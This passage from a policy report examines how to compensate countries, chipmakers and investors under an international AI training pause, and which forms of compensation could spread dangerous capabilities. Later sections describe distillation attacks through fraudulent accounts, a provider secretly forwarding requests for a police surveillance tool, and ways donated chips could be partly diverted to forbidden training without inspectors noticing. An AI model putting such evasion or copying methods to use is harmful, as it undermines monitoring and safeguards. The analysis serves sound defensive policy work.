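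A country that expected to bargain over the rate would have a reason to hide its interest in credits. The fund could avoid this by asking for the country's choice at each of the four rates before drawing one rate at random. The country can't influence the draw, so it does best by answering honestly. If it pretended not to want credits at $2.50 and the fund drew that rate, it would miss a swap it wanted. Governments would dislike a lottery over their whole payment, so the fund could use one for the first 5 percent and set a fixed rate for the rest. That would also limit the cost of honouring the generous rates.

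The fund would have to decide whose choice to count. A digital ministry would probably take more credits than a finance ministry, because it would get to use them. It would be more sensible to ask the cabinet or finance ministry, because they have to weigh AI against schools and roads. The fund should also repeat the offer every year or two. A country that had just connected its clinics might want far more credits than before, while one that had found a hosted model poor in the local language might want none.

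The same method works for training places, power lines or chips, as long as the fund can state what it would supply. It could also test the demands ministers made at the United Nations, by asking how much cash a country would give up for a seat on the agreement's governing council. The answers would need careful interpretation, because a very poor country might care a great deal about the seat but need the money more. Selling seats would also favour rich countries, so it would be better to give poorer countries some representation without charge and use the choices only to decide how to divide the rest of the compensation.

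## What chip-exporting countries and data-centre investors would value

Free access to an AI model would be poor compensation for a chipmaker or for a bank that has lent money to build a data centre. Both can already buy the AI services they want, and a pause would cost them income. TSMC took in $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). If the company spent $100 million a year on AI services (an invented figure), free access would save it about as much each year as it takes in during five hours.

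If a fund let chip-exporting countries and data-centre investors swap cash for inference credits, nearly all of them would keep the cash. It is more useful to compare cash with other ways of supporting their income, such as guaranteed orders, loan guarantees and tariff cuts, and with promises about security.

### How much the exporters depend on AI hardware

Taiwan and South Korea depend on AI hardware far more than the Netherlands and Japan do. Taiwan's exports reached a record $96.76 billion in October 2026, with two categories of technology goods making up 83 percent of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Integrated circuits alone accounted for $31.17 billion, about a third of the total, according to 何's *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (2026). Some of these goods go into phones and ordinary computers,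 but Taiwan's finance ministry attributes the recent growth mainly to investment in AI infrastructure.

Export figures overstate what Taiwan earns, because its companies assemble many servers from imported parts. Taiwan's imports also rose by 75 percent in the year to October. Even so, one Taiwanese research institute expects AI demand to help the economy grow by 12.34 percent in 2026, with the gains concentrated among companies that supply the AI industry.

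South Korea's dependence is newer. Chips made up 51.8 percent of its exports in November 2026, up from 28.4 percent a year earlier, as 박 (2026) reports in *반도체가 열어젖힌 韓 수출 1조달러 시대*. Memory chips alone made up 46.8 percent. AI data centres also need storage drives, transformers, cables and steel, and South Korea's exports of all these rose. Exports equal about half of the country's economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), so a sharp fall in chip sales would affect people well outside the industry.

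Much of the Korean boom comes from higher prices. The value of memory exports rose about 4.5-fold in a year, while the contract price of a standard DRAM chip, the usual working memory in a computer, rose 2.6-fold and the price of a standard flash-memory chip rose 5.4-fold. These prices could fall even without a pause, and South Korea's trade ministry lists price volatility among the risks to exporters, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

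The choice of base year is very important. A fund that based compensation on past exports would start from about $17 billion of chips a month if it used November 2025, and $63 billion if it used November 2026. South Korea would prefer the later figure, and the payers would object that they shouldn't have to insure a price spike. An average over several years would be a reasonable compromise.

The Netherlands has much less at stake. ASML's 2025 revenue was equal to roughly 3 percent of Dutch GDP, and the company pays much of that to suppliers in Germany and elsewhere. Japan sells chipmaking machines, silicon wafers and specialty chemicals, but in 2024 it earned about four times as much from car exports as from exports of chipmaking machines.

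Even if its losses were small, the Dutch government could ask for more than those losses in return for its cooperation, because ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. It may not be well placed to do so, however, because Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

### Which companies would lose most

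| Company | What AI builders buy from it | Its other business | What a pause would probably hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Processors and advanced packaging | Chips for phones, cars and household devices | Orders for its newest processes |
| SK Hynix | Memory, especially the fast stacked kind used beside AI processors | Memory for phones and computers | Memory prices |
| Samsung | Memory and some processors | Phones, televisions, displays | Profits from memory, partly offset by cheaper parts for its phones |
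| ASML | Lithography machines, through chipmakers | Servicing and upgrading machines already in use | Orders for new machines |

TSMC reported in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that high-performance computing brought in 66 percent of its revenue and smartphones 22 percent. High-performance computing includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so 66 percent is an upper limit on TSMC's direct exposure to a pause. The company would keep the AI business that serves inference, and it says that AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors too.

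TSMC's bigger problem is that it has to invest years before its customers need the chips. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and it needs more than five years to develop a new process and bring it into mass production. If a pause began in 2027, TSMC would already have paid for a lot of capacity meant for customers in 2030.

SK Hynix makes almost nothing but memory, so it has little to fall back on. Samsung is better protected because its phone division buys the same memory that its chip division sells. ASML depends on chipmakers expanding. About a quarter of its revenue in 2025 came from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines, and that work would continue under a pause. But a chipmaker that only makes replacements for ageing chips has little reason to order new machines, and the draft treaty would also restrict their sale.

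### Cash, guaranteed orders and new markets

Cash can make up for any of these losses, but it matters who receives it. Foreign investors own more than 70 percent of TSMC's shares, so most of the benefit of compensating the company would leave Taiwan, even though Taiwan's government would have to approve the agreement. Payments to Taiwan's treasury could support workers, suppliers and towns that depend on chip plants, but TSMC might then lobby against the deal.

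Payers could instead guarantee orders by promising to buy a certain number of chips for inference each year, within whatever cap the agreement set. The guarantee would be most useful if it covered several years, since chipmakers plan that far ahead. It would also keep engineers and suppliers in work, which a payment to shareholders would not.

The guarantee would be wasteful if nobody needed the chips. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter, so production costs took $32.30 of every $100 in sales. If payers bought $100 of unwanted chips, some of that $32.30 would be wasted on silicon, chemicals and electricity. They could leave TSMC just as well off by paying it a smaller sum to make nothing. The saving would be less than $32.30, because TSMC would still have to pay for its existing factories. Computers freed from training would also meet some of the demand for inference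 at first, so guaranteed orders make more sense later in a pause, when old chips need replacing.

Payers would also have to decide which product to buy. Guaranteeing orders for finished AI chips would mostly benefit Nvidia, which designs most of them and has a gross margin of more than 70 percent. To support Taiwan and South Korea, payers would do better to guarantee orders for processed wafers and memory.

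Helping exporters move into other chip markets wouldn't replace much AI demand, because those markets are too small. Suppose TSMC lost a quarter of its high-performance computing revenue, or 16.5 percent of its total revenue. Its sales of chips for phones, cars and other devices would have to grow by about half to make up for that. TSMC would need customers more than technical help, since it can already shift production between several of its advanced processes. It says demand for many older types of chip is "not that strong".

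Memory makers could switch more easily, because phones and computers use similar chips. TSMC says expensive components are hurting sales of cheaper consumer devices, so lower memory prices would probably bring some buyers back. SK Hynix and Samsung would then sell plenty of chips, but for much less money. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, already wants to develop exports other than chips. Korean cosmetics exports are growing quickly, but in November they were worth $1.45 billion, about 2 percent as much as chip exports.

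Trade terms could help a wider range of companies. Taiwan sent $32.93 billion of goods to the United States in October, so each percentage point of tariff relief would save Taiwanese sellers and American buyers at most about $330 million a month between them. Taiwan clearly values such relief, since its companies promised in January 2026 to invest $250 billion in the United States in exchange for a cut in US tariffs on most Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. But a lower tariff would not bring back server orders lost to a pause, so it would mainly help Taiwan's other exporters, such as machine-tool makers, whose sales have been flat during the AI boom.

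### What exporters accepted for earlier controls

The United States has persuaded chip exporters to give up sales before, usually without paying them. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines, mainly to keep them from China, and neither announced any payment in return. When the United States extended its own controls to more foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

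South Korean companies received permission instead of money. In 2023 the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended approval to send American equipment to their factories in China. In 2025 it replaced that approval with one-year licences. Aid played a larger part in the early Cold War. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents always chose not to.

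In the recent cases, the exporters mostly gained relief from restrictions the United States had imposed or could impose. They may have agreed partly because they had little choice. Their companies also kept growing, because demand for chips was rising quickly elsewhere. A pause would reduce demand in every market at once, so the same exporters are unlikely to accept one without compensation.

Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that tries to secure AI supply chains, offers a more recent list of benefits. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 members by August 2026, according to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions new opportunities for European business, and the consultancy BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With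 Seven Allies* forecasts that members will gain advanced chips, American AI technology and relief from some export controls. The coalition's projects include a "PAX Pass" and a "Foundry School", according to the news agency IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration on securing AI supply chains in San Francisco (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The plans offer very little money. They include a $250 million fund, about as much as Taiwan exports in two hours, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would finance it.

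Countries that join Pax Silica may also have to stay out of China's rival AI framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports that a draft US letter warns members of this restriction. A pause led jointly by the United States and China would need the opposite arrangement. Pax Silica also attracts chip exporters mainly through the prospect of selling more AI hardware, which a pause would take away.

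### Security assurances for Taiwan

Taiwan might care more about its security than about any of these payments. China claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has never clearly promised to defend it. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips gives other countries a reason to protect them, an idea they call the "silicon shield". A pause that reduced demand for advanced chips could weaken this protection.

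The draft treaty would make Taiwan's position even more awkward because China, as one of its two leaders, would have a say over how many AI chips Taiwan could make. Taiwan would probably object strongly to Chinese inspectors in its chip plants, and no sum of money would make up for their presence.

Payers could offer several things:

- faster delivery of weapons that Taiwan has already ordered
- inspectors from neutral countries
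- a written statement that the agreement doesn't affect Taiwan's political status
- a Chinese commitment not to use force while the agreement lasts

The weapons would be valuable even if the agreement later collapsed, but they would be the hardest item for China to accept. A Chinese commitment would cost no money and, if Taiwan believed it, could be worth more to Taiwan than everything else on the list.

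Beijing would resist any document that treated Taiwan as a state. Pax Silica avoided a similar problem by letting Taiwan endorse its principles separately, as former US State Department adviser Ryan Fedasiuk explains in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). But China isn't a member of that coalition, so its diplomats couldn't veto the wording.

Taiwan's budget offers some evidence of how much it would give up for security. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed about $40 billion of extra defence spending over several years, but the opposition, which controlled the legislature, resisted it. So Taiwanese politicians disagree about what security is worth and whether weapons are the best way to get it. TSMC's foreign shareholders would care much less about security and still want money.

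### What different investors were expecting

A lender to a data centre expects its money back with interest, and gains nothing extra if AI becomes hugely profitable. It would be satisfied with a loan guarantee, under which a government pays whatever the borrower can't. The guarantee costs the government nothing if the borrower keeps paying. It should cover only loans made before governments announced the pause, or banks would finance risky new projects at public expense.

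Some lenders already have private protection. When Meta arranged $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana in 2025, it promised to cover part of the loss if the site's value fell too far after Meta stopped renting it. A public guarantee for a project like that would mostly benefit Meta.

Technology companies knowingly risked losing money in the hope of large profits. Their moral claim is therefore weaker than a lender's, and voters may dislike paying them anything. But they have a lot of political influence, and a payment might stop them from fighting the agreement. They could keep using their data centres for inference, so a capacity purchase guarantee would suit them well. Chipmakers are joining this group. In November 2026 TSMC's board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in each of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Taiwanese portal Yam News.

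### An example with 100,000 chips

The value of a purchase guarantee depends on whether a data centre has lost customers or has had to cut its prices. In an illustrative case, the owner of 100,000 chips rents them out at $2.50 an hour each and sells 90 percent of the hours in a year. A pause then lowers the price to $1.50 and the share of hours sold to 60 percent.

Before the pause: 100,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 × $2.50 = $1.97 billion a year

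During the pause: 100,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.60 × $1.50 = $0.79 billion a year

The owner's revenue falls by $1.18 billion. If a government buys the lost 30 percent of hours at the new market price, it pays $0.39 billion for 263 million hours at $1.50 each. The owner still loses $0.79 billion, all of it because of the lower price. The data centre sells as many hours as before, 788 million, but earns $1 less for each.

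The government can't make up the lost revenue by buying more hours at the market price, because the owner has few left to sell. It would have to pay cash or guarantee a higher price. To restore all the lost revenue through the 263 million hours alone, it would have to pay $4.50 an hour, three times the market price, so most of the payment would in effect be cash.

Suppose the owner has to pay $0.9 billion a year on its loans and $0.2 billion a year to run the site at 60 percent use. Raising use to 90 percent would add about $30 million a year in electricity, assuming each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

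| Support | Yearly cost to the government | Shortfall for the lender | Owner's yearly profit | Computing time for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.31 billion | $0 | None |
| Loan guarantee | $0.31 billion | $0 | $0 | None |
| Buying unsold hours at $1.50 | $0.39 billion | $0 | About $0.05 billion | 263 million hours |
| Cash for all lost revenue | $1.18 billion | $0 | $0.87 billion | None |

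The owner made about $0.84 billion a year before the pause. If governments replaced all its lost revenue with cash, it would make slightly more than that, because idle chips use less electricity. Governments should therefore compensate for lost profit rather than lost revenue.

In this case, buying the unsold hours is better than guaranteeing the loan. It costs $0.08 billion more, but it also protects the lender and gives the government 263 million hours of computing. This would change if the owner had borrowed less. With loan payments of only $0.5 billion, the owner could pay its lender without help, so the guarantee would cost nothing, while the purchase would still cost $0.39 billion.

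A purchase guarantee can also remove an owner's reason to look for other customers if the government will buy every unsold hour at the market price. The guaranteed price should therefore be a little below the market price, and the guarantee should cover a fixed number of hours.

### Giving the hours to developing countries

The government could donate the computing hours it buys to developing countries, so that one payment supports both the data centre's owner and the people who use its computers. Once the government has decided to support the owner, the only extra cost of letting someone use the chips is electricity, about 11 cents an hour. Donating the hours is worthwhile if the recipients value them at more than that.

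But the government couldn't honestly claim to have given $0.39 billion to each group. The owner receives that amount in money, while the hours may be worth less than that to the recipient country. If the country valued them at 40 cents per dollar of their price, they would count as about $0.16 billion of compensation, and it might reasonably ask for the rest of what it was owed in cash.

Many countries would struggle to use so much computing. Suppose each chip processes 1,000 tokens a second while running a mid-sized model, and a clinic's request and its answer take 6,000 tokens. A medium-sized data centre providing 263 million chip-hours a year could then handle about 430 million requests a day. In a low-income country of 50 million people where two in every thousand use a chatbot, 100,000 users making ten requests each a day would need only about 0.2 percent of that capacity.

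India's software companies could use far more free hours, but these would partly replace services they already buy. Data-centre owners would then lose paying customers, and market prices might fall further, when lower prices are already the largest part of the owner's problem in this example. It would be better to reserve free hours for schools, clinics, universities and small companies that wouldn't otherwise buy them.

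Raw computing time is also hard to use. A health ministry would need engineers to choose a model, run it and keep it secure. Most low-income countries would get more from a finished service that a company or charity ran on the donated chips. The government could start with a small share of the hours, increase it as demand grew, and stop paying for electricity that nobody needed. Buying every unsold hour in the hope that poor countries will use it would mostly subsidise data-centre owners.

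### What the Gulf states want

Gulf state funds would be the hardest investors to satisfy with money because they already have so much. Abu Dhabi's funds alone manage more than $1.5 trillion. They do invest in AI for profit, and one of them, MGX, owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their governments' agreements suggest that they also want a place in AI development. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, describes the deals that the Trump administration announced in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates would get a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and permission to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal included more than $80 billion in AI investments between Saudi and American companies. In November 2025 the United States approved initial sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi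 company Humain. Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and the Emirates are also a member.

The Emirates seem to want some independence in AI as well as income. The Gulf's plentiful energy and land give it a commercial reason to build data centres at home, but they don't explain why an Abu Dhabi research institute has spent years training its own models, called Falcon. The Emirates have accepted limits on that independence, as American companies are due to operate much of the Abu Dhabi campus. CNAS recommends safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

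Cash could replace the lost returns but not the role that these governments hoped to play. A capacity purchase guarantee would preserve more of that role, particularly if payers bought computing hours from Gulf data centres and used them to serve Africa and South Asia. The Emirates would still be an important supplier of AI to other countries, even though they couldn't train frontier models. Like other states with AI programmes, they might also ask for a vote on when to raise the training limit.

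## Which forms of compensation could spread dangerous capabilities

A Gulf data centre that ran existing models for Africa and South Asia could also train new ones. Most forms of compensation carry some similar risk. Payers can compare them by asking whether a benefit immediately adds to the recipient's AI capabilities, whether anyone can observe how the recipient uses it, and whether the payer can take it back.

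Which forms of compensation are dangerous depends on whether the payer is worried about people misusing existing models, such as to attack computer networks or spy on political opponents, or about helping someone build stronger models, which a pause is supposed to prevent. A free chatbot account could help a criminal write malicious software, but it wouldn't enable him to train a frontier model. A thousand AI chips would be far more than the criminal needed, but a government could use them for a forbidden training run.

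Compensation that spreads the means to build AI could also make the AI race more dangerous after a pause than it was before. It could create several new frontier developers, and Dennis and colleagues warn that developers who face more competitors may feel pressure to cut back on safety testing.

### What attackers can already get

Criminals and hostile governments already have access to capable AI. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

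Compensation in the form of ordinary models that anyone can rent or download would therefore add little to the risk. The NCSC also found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The newest models are more worrying. A week later, the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation. A recipient that got a restricted model such as Mythos 5.2 would gain much more than one that got Fable 5.2, which is already on sale. So a payer should judge each benefit by how much it adds to what the recipient could get anyway.

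Governments can misuse AI too. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that engineers working on a system for a Chinese police bureau had built a tool to compare people's movements with police records. They thought they were using a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek was secretly forwarding their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic discovered the project because the requests reached its computers, and it could not have seen the same work on a model that the police had downloaded.

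### What money could buy

Cash adds no AI capability until the recipient spends it. A government that wanted to break the pause would mainly need computing time, and it is possible to estimate how much. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum in a commonly used number format. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty:

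10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

That would cost about $1.7 million at the rental price of $2.50 an hour used in the earlier data-centre example. Almost any government could already afford this, so withholding cash compensation would not stop it.

At the same price, a much larger run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.7 billion, which a generous cash settlement could cover. But the government would also need 100,000 H100s for about 290 days. Inspectors would probably notice a run that size if they knew where the world's AI chips were, and if they didn't know, the pause would already have a serious problem with or without cash compensation.

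Money can also buy things that are harder to trace, such as experienced researchers or stolen model weights. Payers could ask for accounts of how the money was spent, but these would show little, because a government can use its other revenue for AI. Controlling the sale of chips is more useful than controlling how cash is spent.

### Resale and distillation

Hosted access to a model gives recipients new capabilities immediately, but the provider can monitor use and close accounts. This makes it one of the safer in-kind benefits, although neither monitoring nor closing accounts gives the provider complete control.

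A ministry could resell its free credits by letting a middleman send other people's requests through its account, and the provider might not know who had sent them. Dennis and colleagues mention a similar problem with charging less in poor countries, since users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Reselling free credits would be even more tempting. In the earlier example, a low-income country had almost no use for $96 million of its $100 million in credits. If a reseller offered 50 cents on the dollar, the country could make $48 million from them.

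The other problem is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, it had attributed over 151 million further exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

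A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also lists OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models among the targets. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, which is a much stronger claim than that it happened. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic are neutral observers of Chinese AI. The advisory also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out that January. The agencies may have meant later versions.

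Even if they exaggerate how much the companies gained, copying on this scale would be a problem for a compensation scheme. The copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that it can also gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning is useful for both. Filters that block dangerous questions are therefore only a partial defence.

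A large package of credits could easily pay for distillation. At the 8 cents per request in the earlier clinic example, 151 million exchanges would cost about $12 million. Long programming tasks cost more, but even at ten times that price the total would be about $120 million.

The draft treaty's training limits might not catch it either. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in total, and uses them to train an existing model with 70 billion weights:

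6 × 70 billion × 20 billion = 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is just below the level at which a developer would need permission. Distillation on its own usually brings a weaker model closer to a stronger one, so it mostly spreads existing abilities. But access to a hosted model can also help people build stronger models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model design, as well as to collect answers.

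Restricting access seems to help. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't open to the public. It also said that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to models with weaker safeguards. So payers could offer ordinary models widely and reserve the most dangerous ones for organisations they can check.

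### Finished services and raw computing time

The risks of inference credits depend on what they buy. Credits for a finished model have the same risks as hosted access, except that a large balance is easier to resell. Credits for raw computing time let the recipient install its own software, which could include training software.

About $1.7 million of raw computing credits would pay for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so a $100 million allowance would cover more than 50. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that rent out hardware directly from those that bundle it with ready-made tools. Direct rental suits skilled engineers who want to design their own systems. During a pause, though, a payer would usually do better to offer ready-made tools, because most clinics and schools don't need anything else.

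The provider can still cut off either kind of service. It can also look for signs of training, such as large numbers of chips running together for weeks. Monitoring this is easier than checking chips in another country, so raw computing credits are less risky than a gift of the same chips.

### Chips on the recipient's soil

Donated chips can be used to answer users' requests at some times and to train a model at others. The more chips a recipient has, the faster it could complete a prohibited training run. These figures again assume 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

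| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would need two years, which implies that each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A developer might get close to that speed by calculating with less precise numbers. A thousand chips would then need about 12 days, so the times in the table could be two or three times too long.

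A run at the limit wouldn't produce a frontier model today. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, equivalent to nearly four months on 1,000 H100s. The greater danger comes later, as better methods let the same amount of computing train more capable models. A data centre that seemed harmless when the payer donated it might be able to train a dangerous model five years later.

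The best protection is to donate only as much capacity as people will use. In the earlier example, chatbot users in a low-income country of 50 million people make a million requests a day, and one chip can handle 14,400 a day at the assumed speed. About 70 chips running at full capacity could serve the whole country, and 140 would leave plenty of room for busy periods. A forbidden run on all 140 would take nearly seven months, during which the country would have no chatbot service.

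India would need many more chips, and a purely local system large enough to serve its software industry could also complete a forbidden training run in days. It would be safer to serve most of that demand from data centres that inspectors already monitor, in India or elsewhere. Text chatbots work well even when the data centre is far away. Smaller local systems could handle tax and medical records that the government doesn't want to send abroad.

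Dividing the chips among many small sites wouldn't solve the problem. A donor that gave 100 hospitals 16 H100s each would put 1,600 chips in the country, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they could all work together at full speed. Slow connections between sites would make this much harder, but inspectors should still count the national total.

Inspectors would also have to watch for partial diversion. The owner of a 1,000-chip data centre could use 100 of its chips for forbidden training and reach 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, and the public would notice only slightly slower service, so an annual inspection might come too late. Scher and colleagues would begin with continuous physical access for inspectors and move towards tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish inference from training. These would allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections,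 but they need further development.

### Weights, training methods and research grants

Model weights are the hardest benefit to take back, because anyone who holds a copy can make more. The recipient can run the model without supervision and train it further to remove its safeguards. The recipient could also use the weights as a starting point for a stronger model.

These risks are serious only if the weights are private. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the draft treaty's limit, and is already free to download. Helping a university run it would add hardly any danger. But sharing a private frontier model with many governments would give thieves many places to steal it from. If 20 governments received the weights and each had an independent 5 percent chance of losing them in the first year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 64 percent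 (1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64).

Training methods are just as hard to take back, and a payer can't easily observe how the recipient uses them. They don't immediately add much if the recipient has no chips, but for a recipient with chips, a better method works like extra hardware. If it made training three times more efficient, 16 H100s could match the results of the five-year run in about 20 months.

The risk of a research grant depends mostly on its subject, since work on crop diseases is much safer than work on training large models. The payer can monitor the research through publications and visits, and withhold the next payment if the work changes direction, but the researchers keep what they have learned.

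The table compares the forms, assuming that a payer offers no safeguards beyond the normal ones.

| Form | Adds AI capability at once? | Can others observe its use? | Can the payer take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | No | Poorly, though large chip purchases are visible | Only payments not yet made | Buying the means to build stronger models |
| Hosted access | Yes | Mostly, unless users hide behind resellers | Yes, apart from answers already saved | Misuse and distillation |
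| Credits for finished models | Yes | Mostly, as with hosted access | Yes, if unspent | Resale |
| Credits for raw computing time | Yes, with skilled engineers | Partly | Yes, if unspent | Forbidden training |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Yes, once they have power and staff | Only with good monitoring | Only by physically removing them | Forbidden training |
| Public model weights | Very little | No | No | Little beyond the existing risk |
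| Private model weights | Yes | No | No | Misuse, theft and a head start on stronger models |
| Training methods | Only with enough chips | Hardly | No | Building stronger models |
| Research grants | Rarely | Partly | Only payments not yet made | Depends on the subject |

Cash carries less risk than one might expect because it doesn't directly help anyone misuse a model. Hosted access adds more capability, but the provider has a good chance of noticing misuse. Chips in a well-monitored data centre might be safer than cash if anyone can buy chips, so the ranking depends partly on how well the rest of the pause works.

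### The bargain over civil nuclear technology

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known attempt to share a technology in return for restraint. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civil nuclear activities. Under Article IV, they have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help should share equipment, materials and knowledge, with particular attention to developing countries. Under Article VI, all members promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

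Some civil nuclear technology can also be used to make bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a weapon, and reprocessing used fuel can produce plutonium. As Carnegie Endowment (2017) explains, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits peaceful use of this technology under international monitoring, but the United States has tried to limit its spread further. In 2004, President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling it to countries that didn't already have it, but they couldn't agree. The Obama administration then tried to add restrictions to some of its own nuclear agreements.

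Another approach is to promise countries a reliable supply of nuclear fuel so that they don't need to make their own. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) notes numerous proposals for such assurances. Hosted access to an AI model would work similarly. The recipient would get answers from the model, as it would get fuel from a foreign plant, while the supplier would keep the equipment that could make something dangerous.

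### Whether nuclear aid spread weapons

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civil nuclear aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them, even when the aid consisted of training scientists or supplying research reactors. His study, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), used statistical models and data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000. His explanation is that civil aid gives a country skills and equipment that make a weapons programme easier, and that such a programme becomes more tempting if the country later faces a security threat.

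His later book's cases include US assistance to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. The Iranian case is a warning for AI compensation because the United States helped a friendly government that was later replaced by a hostile one. A payer that trained engineers or built a data centre would have to consider who might control them in 20 years.

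In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compiled data on technical cooperation projects by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects civil nuclear facilities. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the production and treatment of nuclear fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA also supports projects in medicine and farming, so this finding is a reason to choose the subject of aid carefully. It also suggests that sending aid through an international body doesn't by itself make it safe.

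In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a response to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) questioned how much civil aid matters. Kroenig's own research had focused on sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or help with enrichment, and found that countries that received it were more likely to get the bomb. If sensitive assistance matters most, ordinary training and reactors may contribute less to proliferation.

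In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes and concluded that the link to weapons is much weaker than people often assume. A power programme increases a country's technical ability, but it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. A country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller's findings don't directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann studied aid agreements rather than power programmes.

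Only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can have a large effect on all of these results. Countries also don't receive aid at random. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a research reactor, and Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, some of which face dangerous neighbours. Researchers can adjust for known threats but not for secret intentions. The number of agreements is also a rough measure of help, since one agreement might produce a reactor and another only a few visits.

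The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that peaceful aid is automatically harmless, but not to predict how much AI aid would increase the risk. The comparison also breaks down in several ways:

- A reactor can't be copied, but model weights can.
- A country needs a separate military project to turn civil nuclear skills into a bomb, while a general AI model can write medical software and hacking tools without any conversion.
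- AI engineers and chips are already much more widespread than enrichment plants were, so aid would make less difference in many countries.
- The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, whereas a pause would also stop the leading AI countries from training stronger models.

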